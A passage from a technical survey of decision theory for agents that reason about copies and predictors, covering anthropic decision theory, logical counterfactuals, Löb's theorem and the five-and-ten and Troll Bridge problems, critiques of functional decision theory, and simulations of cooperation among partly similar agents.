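Armstrong calls the general approach anthropic decision theory and describes it as UDT applied to problems of self-location. Each copy asks "what should all of us do?" instead of "which copy am I?", and uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. For agents that aren't identical, he defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of decisions they could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if believing it leads the agents to make it true. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who both believe "we will choose alike" will both cooperate, so their belief will be true. If they both believe "we will choose differently", both will defect and their belief will be false. An agent following anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given those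 linkings.

Agents may disagree about which of several linkings to adopt, since some linkings will favour one side. Armstrong leaves this negotiation problem unsolved. For agents that aren't identical, he claims only that following the theory allows certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory.

### Values that refer to "me"

The approach works well when all the copies want the same thing. UDT's utility function assigns values to complete histories, each of which contains every copy, so it cannot express indexical values such as "the money should go to *me*, the one who is awake now". Identical agents with such values can conflict. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong".

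UDT allows an agent to value its copies unequally, as long as its values don't change when it learns where it is. For example, it could care ten times as much about the copy in the left-hand room as about the one in the right-hand room, but it would have to do so whichever room it was in.

For selfish agents, Armstrong finds that the answer depends on the definition of selfishness. Suppose Beauty has no life before the experiment. On heads, the researchers create either Beauty or an otherwise identical woman, Snow White, with equal chances, and on tails they create both. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores Snow White's losses on heads. A rule of buying the coupon is then worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so she will pay up to £2/3. If she identifies with whichever woman exists on heads, the rule is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she will pay up to £1/2. Armstrong has to assume for these results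 that selfish copies treat their decisions as linked, and he admits that a causal theorist could object.

Dai thinks that human values seem at least partly indexical, and that what to do about this is a big open problem. In 2023 Dai remarked that UDT "solves" this problem only by assuming that the agent has no such values. Going back to CDT doesn't seem satisfactory to Dai either, because a selfish agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to stop being selfish in this way. In the earlier example of the red and green rooms, both copies would like to commit before the toss to giving up the unit, although whichever copy lands in the red room will wish it hadn't.

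One reader of Dai's *Where do selfish values come from* (2011) suggests that selfishness could mean caring about a particular individual, including in situations that never came about. A fixed utility function can express this, and it would justify paying in counterfactual mugging because the person who would have received $10,000 is the same individual. It helps less after duplication, when two people have an equal claim to be the original and each wants the money for itself. Replying to a related proposal, Dai said that someone who adopted fixed values of this kind would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might want to think for a long time before adopting them.

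These difficulties have led some people to suspect that CDT and UDT differ only over what the agent values. That is plausible for the copy in the red room, which has to lose something so that another copy can gain. It doesn't explain the twin case, where each twin cares only about its own payoff and the theories differ on whether a twin may treat the other's choice as following from its own.

### Small agents that select policies

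Researchers have started to build agents that choose in this way. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implement a decision rule from infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that may have no hypothesis that describes the real world exactly. Where such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers the worst case its hypotheses allow for each policy and picks the policy whose worst case is best.

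An infra-Bayesian agent updates in a way that keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's expected value to a running total, called the offset, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would discard it. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, the heads branch adds ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 to the offset if the agent's policy is to pay, and nothing if its policy is to refuse. Subtracting the expected loss of ½ × $100 from paying on tails gives $4,950 again.

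In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A policy is a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α responds to the policy itself, predicting one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)\,] + (1-p),$$

which rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and two boxes below it, earning the highest possible average reward on both sides.

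Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn. The simulation confirms that policy selection works once the agent has that information, but it doesn't show how an agent could discover it. The researchers acknowledge that an agent following EDT would also take one box when the predictor is accurate.

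The worst-case rule had more to do in another experiment, in which agents repeatedly chose between two options that paid out at different rates. In "risky" worlds, the option that paid out more often also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured *regret*, the shortfall from what an agent that knew the true world would expect to earn. Here are the median results for the infra-Bayesian agent and for Bayesian agents that always picked whichever option looked best:

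| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the heavy losses of the Bayesian agent with a badly mistaken prior, and did as well as the one with an accurate prior when most worlds were risky. When most worlds were safe, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent with an accurate prior had.

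## What would follow if the agent chose otherwise

Aryal and colleagues told their agent how the prediction would vary with its policy. Without that information, an agent has to work out for itself what would happen if it chose differently, which is hard for an agent that knows its own source code. If a deterministic program will return "cooperate", supposing that it returns "defect" contradicts arithmetic. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so from the supposition that the program defects, one can derive both that its twin defects and that its twin cooperates.

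Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such impossible suppositions *counterpossibles*. People seem able to reason about some of them. For example, they can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, meaning roughly that computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This description would still seem right if someone proved that P and NP are different, but formal logic gives no reason to prefer it to any other description.

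Conditional probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain it won't take an act, it gives the act probability zero, so any probability conditional on the act is 0/0, which is undefined. With a little uncertainty the fraction is defined, but it still may not be sensible. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an agent that will take the better of two acts only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. Conditional on taking the better act, the agent expects to be damaged and would pay to have itself reset. The better act therefore looks bad to the agent, although choosing it in the normal way would do no harm.

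CDT can avoid the contradiction by cutting the act off from its causes and setting it directly. Theories that intervene on the computation, or condition on its output, can't do this, because the supposed change is in the computation itself.

### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty appears even when an agent is alone and knows everything about its situation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe is a program U that returns 5 if the agent takes 5, and 10 if it takes 10. The agent is a program A that knows both programs' source code and follows these rules:

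1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A takes 5 then U returns x, and if A takes 10 then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent will, surprisingly, find a proof that 5 is better. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

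Suppose the agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express the claim that a sentence P has a proof in PA. Logicians write this claim as □P. In the form that Levine (2026) gives in *Math for AI Safety*, Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if PA proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves. This may be surprising, since □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it. If P is a contradiction, the theorem implies that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

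The proof is short. As *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) explains, it needs only three conditions on provability. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that it does so. PA knows that anything that follows from provable sentences by a single "if–then" step is provable too. And PA proves □P → □□P, so it knows that the first condition holds. Now take a self-referring sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", and assume that PA proves □P → P. PA can reason as follows:

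1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable, and so is "S is provable". Therefore P is provable.
2. If P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 is what S says, so PA has now proved S, and it can prove that S is provable.
4. By steps 2 and 3, P is true.

To apply this to the two bills, let P be the sentence "if A takes 5 then U returns 5, and if A takes 10 then U returns 0".

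1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take 10. In classical logic an "if–then" sentence with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can check steps 1 to 3 from the source code, which means that it proves □P → P.
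5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. PA has proved nothing false, since P is true in the logician's sense. The agent goes wrong by treating "if A takes 10 then U returns 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took 10. It takes 5 because of the proof, and the proof is correct only because the agent takes 5, so further thought won't reveal an error.

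This agent is slightly rigged, since only a proof that favours 5 can move it from its default of taking 10. If an agent instead acted on the first proof it found about both options, its choice would depend on the order of its search. If it tried short proofs first, it would take 10 here, because reading the universe's source code is enough to show what each bill is worth. But if someone replaced the universe with a longer program that does the same thing, the proof from the source code would become longer while the spurious proof hardly changed, and the agent could find the spurious one first.

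People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who imagines taking the $5 instead might think "I'd have to be blind", but this odd prediction is harmless because the $5 still looks worse. The formal agent makes its odd prediction about the $10, the better option, and so never takes it.

### Taking any act that one can rule out

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* repairs the agent with a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, and therefore whether a sentence has a proof of any length. It follows three steps:

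1. If the proof system proves that the agent won't take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a utility that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the act with the highest utility.

The first step blocks the spurious proof about the $10. From the universe's code, the system can prove that taking 10 returns 10. If it could also prove that taking 10 returns 0, it could conclude that the agent doesn't take 10, and the agent would then take 10. The system would have proved something false, which can't happen if it is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Löb's theorem no longer yields the spurious proof, because a proof of P would now make P false instead of true.

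The same argument works in Newcomb's problem. The universe program calls the agent's code once for the prediction and once for the act, so the system can prove that one-boxing returns $1,000,000 and two-boxing returns $1,000. It can't prove any other values, so the agent takes one box. The agent also cooperates with an exact copy. More generally, if its proof system shows that one act is best, the agent takes it.

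The guarantee is limited in several ways. If the system can't prove any utility for one of the acts, the agent has no answer. An agent that runs on a real computer also has to limit the length of its proofs, and the problem description doesn't determine the right limit. According to *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the method also fails if utilities can be arbitrary real numbers, because even the oracle can't always tell which of two such numbers is larger. In discussion, the halting-oracle model's author called games between different algorithms moderately difficult and said there was "no foothold at all" on games with unequal payoffs.

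Soares and Fallenstein describe a version without a separate chicken rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Against a twin, the outcomes in order are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent finds no proof that either act leads to 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. If the system could prove that the agent won't take some act, it could also prove, by the principle of explosion, that this act leads to the best outcome. The agent would then either take that act, which contradicts the first proof, or take another act that provably leads to the best outcome. The agent therefore always gets the best outcome it can prove to be attainable.

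But this argument works only when the algorithm is reasoning about itself, and the method can give absurd answers about another agent's choices. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns "Low", in a problem where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. If the algorithm looks for that program's best option and checks "Medium" first, it picks "Medium". The program provably never returns "Medium", so supposing that it does implies anything, including a payoff of 3.

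*Modal UDT* replaces the programs with formulas of provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. *From halting oracles to modal logic* works through the translation with an agent that gets 10 for its first act and 5 for its second. Write A for "the agent takes the first act" and U for "the payoff is 10". The agent takes the first act if and only if it can prove that doing so pays 10, and the universe pays 10 if and only if the agent takes the first act:

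$$A \leftrightarrow \Box(A \to U), \qquad U \leftrightarrow A.$$

Replacing U with A gives A ↔ □(A → A). Since "A → A" is trivially provable, A is true, and the agent takes the first act. Because every reference to the agent's own act is inside a □, a theorem guarantees that such equations have a definite solution. An ordinary program can find it, so researchers don't need an oracle to calculate what the agent would do.

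Modal UDT also has a stronger guarantee for problems where the outcome provably depends only on which act the agent takes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that on these problems it does at least as well as any rival theory written in the same logic, if its proof system can prove what the rival would do and what outcome the rival would get. For each version of modal UDT, one can still construct a problem of this kind on which it does badly. Adding some true axioms to its proof system would fix its choice on that problem.

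The guarantee doesn't extend to problems in which someone predicts the agent. If a predictor fills the opaque box only when it can *prove* that the agent will take one box, modal UDT takes whichever act its designers made the default. This seriously limits it as a theory of how to choose among similar agents, since the other agents are often reasoning about the chooser too.

### Acts that the agent never takes

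In most decisions, an agent has no proof of what each act will lead to, so it needs probabilities. The agent may not know its own output until it has finished deliberating, and until then it could treat that output as uncertain. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out.

The best-developed account of such probabilities is the *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before they are proved or refuted, and improves them over time. Levine describes it as a market. Each day, every sentence has a price that serves as its probability, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

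An agent could use these prices to estimate the payoff conditional on each act, then take the act with the highest estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant shows that this can fail even with the two bills. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the market's money and spends it on two conditional bets:

- if the agent takes 5, it gets 5
- if the agent takes 10, it gets 0

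The trader is rich enough to set the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet was accurate. The second is void because its condition wasn't met, so the trader gets its money back. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in every later round. The agent's belief about the $10 stays wrong because the agent never takes it.

This is a worst case, since nobody expects the richest trader to bet so perversely. The choice between the two bills, taken alone, also has a simpler solution. Readers of Garrabrant's essay point out that an inductor could give probability 1 to anything already proved and keep its prices consistent with it, and the value of each bill is easy to prove. But the inductor is meant for problems in which the agent can't find such proofs and has to generalise from experience, and it gets no experience of acts it never takes.

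*Forced exploration* makes the agent take each act with some small probability ε. A bet on the $10 then pays or loses money often enough to correct the price, and the agent learns to take the $10 in nearly all rounds. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the rest. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

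Exploration is dangerous if some acts are disastrous. An agent with a 1% chance of trying a fatal option at each decision has a 63% chance of trying it at least once in 100 decisions. Exploration can also mislead an agent about what would happen if it adopted a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read applicants' source code. The interviewer may not be able to foresee a theft that happens as a random experiment, or may overlook it as a one-off. The applicant could conclude from such experiments that stealing is worthwhile, but an applicant who stole as a matter of policy wouldn't get the job.

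For agents that resemble each other, this second problem is worse than the occasional bad act. Suppose an agent plays repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to predict its choice and copy it. The opponent can't tell which rounds are experiments, so it cooperates with the same probability q in those rounds as in the others. With the payoffs in the twin table, the agent learns that cooperating earns 2q and defecting earns 1 + 2q, which are the values CDT gives. The agent therefore learns to defect, and its opponent learns to expect this. Both end up earning about 1 per round, when steady cooperation would have earned them 2.

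Random exploration works like a randomised experiment, which cuts the act off from its usual causes. It teaches an evidential agent about the effects of its acts but removes the correlation that was supposed to make it cooperate. Without exploration, though, nothing guarantees that its beliefs about defecting or cooperating will ever be right. (Garrabrant's second obstacle is that a logical inductor has no fixed prior from which to choose a policy once it has computed a fact.)

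### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and forced exploration both keep an agent from being sure what it will do. Sam Eisenstat devised Troll Bridge, a problem in which these safeguards cause trouble. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the purely logical version, crossing counts as being for a bad reason if PA is inconsistent.

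Suppose the agent crosses only if it can prove in PA that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise wades. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing is worth 10. Together with the proof of B, this shows that the agent doesn't cross, since it can't get both 10 and −10.
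3. But the proof that made the agent cross is one that PA can check, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent has proved that it would be blown up if it crossed, so it wades. Its caution is understandable, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that. But the agent's certainty seems wrong. It ought to be unsure what would happen on the bridge, but it reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

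The mistake loses more utility when the agent reasons with probabilities. Suppose the agent takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, except that it crosses if it ever assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this exception. An agent that thought there was a 1% risk of the troll blowing up the bridge would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and should cross.

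But suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. Crossing then has a lower expected utility than wading, so the agent could cross only because of the exception, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, crossing provably leads to −10. An agent that gives proved statements a probability of 1 therefore refuses to cross, however small it thought the risk was. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

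If the agent uses a logical inductor, explores, and faces a troll that also punishes exploration, it may cross safely for a long time and collect 10 each time. Despite this experience, it eventually finds the proof and stops crossing.

One possible defense of the agent is that if it would cross only out of madness, it is right to expect the outcome a mad agent would get. But this rules out crossing before the agent has considered what crossing leads to. A chess player who judged moves this way might reject a good move because only a bad player would make it, when the only evidence that the move was bad was that the player had rejected it.

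The agent's reasoning resembles the argument against smoking in the smoking lesion problem. A hidden fault inclines the agent towards an act and also causes harm, and the agent avoids the act because it would be evidence of the fault. The tickle defence doesn't obviously help, because the agent can't establish by inspection that its own logic is consistent.

Another proposal was to judge a conditional by the length of its proof. The reasoning was that a conditional is spurious when its shortest proof relies on the fact that the agent won't take the act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* introduced Troll Bridge as an argument against an idea of this kind. Another objection is that one can change the verdict by altering the proof system so that some proofs become longer than others.

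### Counterfactuals or conditional probabilities

Supporters of FDT can say that Troll Bridge shows what is wrong with treating a choice as evidence. They want a *logical counterfactual*, a claim about what would be true if a computation returned an output that it doesn't return. The consistency of PA doesn't depend on what the agent's function returns, so it should stay fixed when the agent imagines crossing. The agent would then weigh a small risk against a gain of 10, and cross.

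This is the answer most people want, but it relies on knowing which mathematical facts to hold fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the graph to specify this. Soares and Fallenstein explain why the graph is hard to build even for twins. The agent has to recognise that its twin runs the same algorithm, perhaps written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph must also separate the part of the opponent that depends on the agent from the part that is random. Some algorithms are correlated with the agent's without referring to it, such as those of other agents that use a rough model of the agent's behaviour. Nobody has a general rule for how a change in one algorithm's output should affect such algorithms.

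Supporters could relax the demand for a correct graph and let an agent hold any counterfactual beliefs that its experience hasn't contradicted, much as probability theory allows many priors. An agent could then cross the troll's bridge. But it could also defect against its twin, believing that its own choice would make no difference to the twin's. To favour cooperation, the theory needs a rule that excludes this belief.

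The other side follows Dai in conditioning on the output of the agent's own source code. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that one can write both UDT and FDT with conditional probabilities instead of logical counterfactuals. The agent then doesn't have to separate the part of an opponent that depends on it from the part that doesn't, because an opponent that resembles the agent less just has a lower conditional probability of making the same choice.

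Another argument, based on betting, suggests that an agent's estimate of what an act would lead to should agree with its estimate conditional on taking that act. If the two differ, a bookmaker can offer the agent a series of bets on which it is sure to lose overall. The argument doesn't show how the agent should arrive at either estimate.

Those who rely on conditional probabilities still have to explain how the agent gets reasonable ones for outputs its code won't return. Logical inductors keep these probabilities defined as long as the agent is uncertain, but Garrabrant's rich trader can leave them badly wrong. Exploration corrects them in the two-bill problem, but it also loses the agent the cooperation of similar agents. Troll Bridge is a further difficulty, because the agent reasons correctly from its conditional probabilities and still makes what looks like a plain mistake.

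It may be possible to combine the two approaches. An agent could calculate its counterfactual estimates separately but require them to match its conditional probabilities in the situation it is actually in, while letting them differ inside a hypothetical argument. The Troll Bridge proof depends on the step "if I could prove that crossing is bad, I wouldn't choose to cross", which fails if the agent's counterfactual estimate for crossing could stay high despite the proof. Both estimates can then favour crossing, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Nobody has yet constructed an agent that meets this requirement.

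A different approach is to avoid impossible suppositions altogether. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests that the agent should set aside enough of what it knows about itself for each option to become consistent again. With the two bills, it would forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Every value of p describes a possible agent, and that agent expects

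$$5p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 5p,$$

which is highest when p is 0. The agent takes the $10 without a chicken rule or any exploration. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten what it will do.

In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, the agent would imagine replacing its decision function with one that returns "defect", in itself and in every process linked to it. This supposition is consistent because the new function does return "defect". But Leong leaves open how closely the new function has to resemble the old one. The agent also still has to know which other processes are linked to its own.

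## How similar the other agent has to be

An exact copy clearly runs the agent's function, but few other agents do. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether a physical process runs a given function.

MacAskill imagines two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. If people there read the sign as we do, their calculator gives the negative of the sum, so it computes a different function from ours. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function in another notation. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is right. MacAskill thinks the same is true of a predictor that simulates the agent, so FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of how to interpret the simulation. Far too many other things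 may also match the agent's algorithm. If some part of the US economy happened to match it under some interpretation, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) replies that nobody needs to know what the foreign calculator is really computing. Two functions f and g match if there is a reversible relabelling σ of the inputs and τ of the outputs such that

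$$g(\sigma(x)) = \tau(f(x))$$

for every input x that the relabelling covers. For the calculators, σ changes nothing and τ flips the sign. An agent following this version of FDT first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that match its own, and departs from CDT only if it expects to gain by doing so, given the probability that the match is real. Suppose a player in the twin case gives a match probability p and otherwise expects the other player to defect. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 1, so the player cooperates if p is above 1/2. The economy causes no trouble, because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could exploit.

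Relabelling alone doesn't show that two processes are linked, because any two processes that each act only once can be made to match by relabelling one's output as the other's. The agent needs some reason to think they would still match if it had chosen otherwise, which brings back the problem of logical counterfactuals. Demski, in comments on MacAskill's draft, accepts that this indeterminacy is a serious challenge for FDT, but suggests that logical counterfactuals may be partly subjective, as priors are. Demski also has other reasons for wanting there to be facts about which computation is running, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering.

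### Sharp jumps in advice

MacAskill also objects that a tiny physical change could reverse FDT's advice. Suppose some condition, like the lesion in the smoking problem, makes people likely to take one box and also causes the money to be in the opaque box. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose the condition has this effect through a person who checks the agent for the condition and puts the money in the box if they find it. This person seems to be a predictor, so presumably the agent should take one box. Between these cases are others in which the person only partly or hardly understands what they are doing, and FDT's advice has to switch somewhere among them.

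Demski replies that every theory has sharp switches. An option worth 1 beats an option worth 0.999, and a slight change can reverse their order. But very little is at stake in that example, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent's estimate of what it gains by taking one box would jump by about a million dollars. An agent could avoid the jump by giving a probability p to the predictor's being linked to its function. If a linked predictor is always right, taking one box is better by

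$$\$1{,}000{,}000\,p - \$1{,}000,$$

which rises smoothly and passes zero at p = 0.001. This is a good answer if the agent is unsure how the predictor works. It doesn't help an agent that knows every physical detail, if MacAskill is right that there is no further fact for p to be the probability of.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts the jumps, and describes a series of predictors in which the advice switches twice. If the predictor bases its prediction only on whether the agent is Scottish or English, the agent should take both boxes. It should usually do the same with a shrewd human judge of character. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent should take one box. But an agent clever enough to detect whether it is in the simulation should take one box there and both in reality.

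An agent's choice can also be linked to the choices of only part of a group. Demski imagines that a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it influenced how they choose in Newcomb's problem. A Scot who had read it might suppose that if she chose differently, the others who read it would too. But a tenth of Scots may be too few to change a prediction based on how Scots in general behave.

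### Two approximations of one theory

Agents that follow the same theory don't necessarily run the same function. No real agent can fully carry out an ideal decision theory, so each has to approximate it, perhaps by sampling possible outcomes or using rules of thumb. According to a 2022 LessWrong post, this approximation is enough to make two followers of FDT defect against each other.

The argument uses the kind of graph that FDT uses. The ideal theory is at the top, with arrows to two different approximations, and each approximation has an arrow to one player's act. When a player sets the output of its own approximation, nothing changes in the other branch, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, as it is under CDT.

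An evidential theorist can use the fact that both approximations come from the same ideal. Suppose a player thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that each approximation independently gives the ideal answer with probability r. The probability that the two players match is then

$$m = r^2 + (1-r)^2.$$

With the twin payoffs, cooperating is the better choice under EDT if m is above 0.75, which is true whenever r is above about 0.854. If r is 0.9, for example, m is 0.82. Under FDT, the players defect even if r is 0.999, provided that their algorithms differ.

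Some supporters of FDT calculate as though partial similarity posed no difficulty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) considers two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. When one sets its function's output to "cooperate", Topper assigns probability 0.8 to the other cooperating. But this uses the correlation as an evidential theorist would. If the two agents have separate nodes, there is no arrow between them to justify the 0.8.

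A coarser description of the function might restore the link. The players may approximate the theory differently on hard problems but apply it exactly on easy ones, and the Prisoner's Dilemma may be easy. The graph could then have a shared node for "the theory applied to easy problems", and setting that node would determine both acts. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly requires two processes to match only on the inputs that matter. For example, two negotiators from one culture might respond the same way to a low offer but have little else in common.

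This works if the players handle the case identically, but someone has to choose how finely to describe the function each player runs. Under a very fine description, even copies in rooms of different colours run different functions, while under a very coarse one, everything that answers "cooperate" or "defect" runs the same function, including a machine that always defects. A useful description would group exactly those agents whose choices would change together, so the agent has to know which agents are linked before it can choose the description. One reader of the 2022 argument doesn't see this as a problem, and regards the nodes as practical modelling devices that different agents may draw differently. But a modeller who merges two nodes because the agents usually agree is again relying on a correlation.

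Another possible repair is for each player to act as though it were setting the ideal theory's output, which partly determines what the other player does. Both would then cooperate, but neither player controls the ideal theory. Shared conventions for approximating the theory could also help, though they would have to be implausibly exact to give two agents the same algorithm, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to follow them. In an evidential calculation, even a rough convention helps because it makes a match more likely.

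EDT doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two developers give their agents different starting principles and the agents then improve themselves, the agents' choices may be only weakly correlated. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* thinks FDT still lacks a way to measure how similar two algorithms are, and that without one we would have only "Self-FDT", which cooperates reliably only with exact copies. Ideally, a test of similarity would apply to each decision separately, since two agents may be similar enough for one decision but not for another.

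### A few defectors among many cooperators

An agent may be certain that it is linked to similar agents but not know whether it is facing one of them. In a problem known as *2TDT-1CDT*, most of a population follows UDT or a similar theory, and a few agents follow CDT. (TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT.) Each agent plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a randomly chosen opponent. The agents know how common each kind is but can't tell which kind they are facing.

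Let s be the share of linked agents, and suppose that the rest always defect. In a large population with the twin payoffs, the linked agents can compare two common choices:

- if they all cooperate, each expects 2s + 0(1 − s) = 2s
- if they all defect, each gets 1

The linked agents cooperate if s is above 1/2. A defector then expects 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s, which is 1 more than a cooperator expects. When 90% of the population is linked, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 2.8. With two linked agents and one defector, as in the problem's name, a linked agent has an even chance of meeting the other one, so cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff.

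Dai finds this troubling because people often recommend UDT on the grounds that a CDT agent would want to adopt it, and here a CDT agent would lose by doing so. The CDT agent should also avoid delegating to an AI system that follows UDT or accidentally becoming correlated with the others. Dai asks how we know that we aren't in such an agent's position.

One reply is that you always benefit when others wrongly believe their choices are correlated with yours, just as you benefit from being able to cheat without getting caught. Another is that the defectors benefit from being a small group. Suppose everyone follows UDT, but 99% are in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. The agents in the red rooms might reason that they could defect while the majority continued to cooperate. Dai objects that the smaller group doesn't always have the advantage. If most agents follow CDT and a few follow UDT, the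 majority defects anyway, and the minority gains nothing.

The example counts against the claim that every agent, whatever it is like now, would do better by joining the linked agents. It doesn't show that the linked agents choose badly. None of them can get 2.8 by defecting, because the others would defect too and they would all get 1.

### Selection when agents can partly recognise each other

Topper simulated a population that started with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperate, and, as a stand-in for CDT, agents that always defect. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before playing, each agent receives a signal that identifies its opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation, their expected payoff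 is 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators.

The simulation had 10,000 agents, each playing 100 games per generation. After each generation, 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. A further 0.1% changed type at random. FDT agents came to dominate even when 90% of the population started as defectors. Without mutations, they didn't spread from that starting point.

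With signals that were right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and had no advantage over the other defectors. They began to take over when the accuracy was around 65%. The payoffs explain why. An FDT agent gains 3 by cooperating if its opponent is also an FDT agent and has received the same signal, and otherwise loses 3. It therefore cooperates only if the probability of both is above 1/2. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out, suppose FDT agents and defectors are equally common. If the accuracy is a, a wrong signal names each of the other two types with probability (1 − a)/2, so the condition is

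$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)/2} \times a > \tfrac12.$$

The left side is 0.51 when a is 0.65, and 0.45 when a is 0.6.

Topper concludes that FDT agents never do worse than CDT agents in this environment. The result depends on the signals and on treating agents with different signals as making separate decisions. In 2TDT-1CDT there are no signals, so the linked agents all make one decision. With Topper's payoffs, the defectors would earn 3 more than the linked agents whenever the latter cooperated. If higher earners had more offspring, defectors would spread until half the population was unlinked, and then cooperation would stop. Selection can therefore favour cooperation between linked agents when they can recognise each other, but Dai's puzzle remains for agents that can't.

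### What learning systems and language models do

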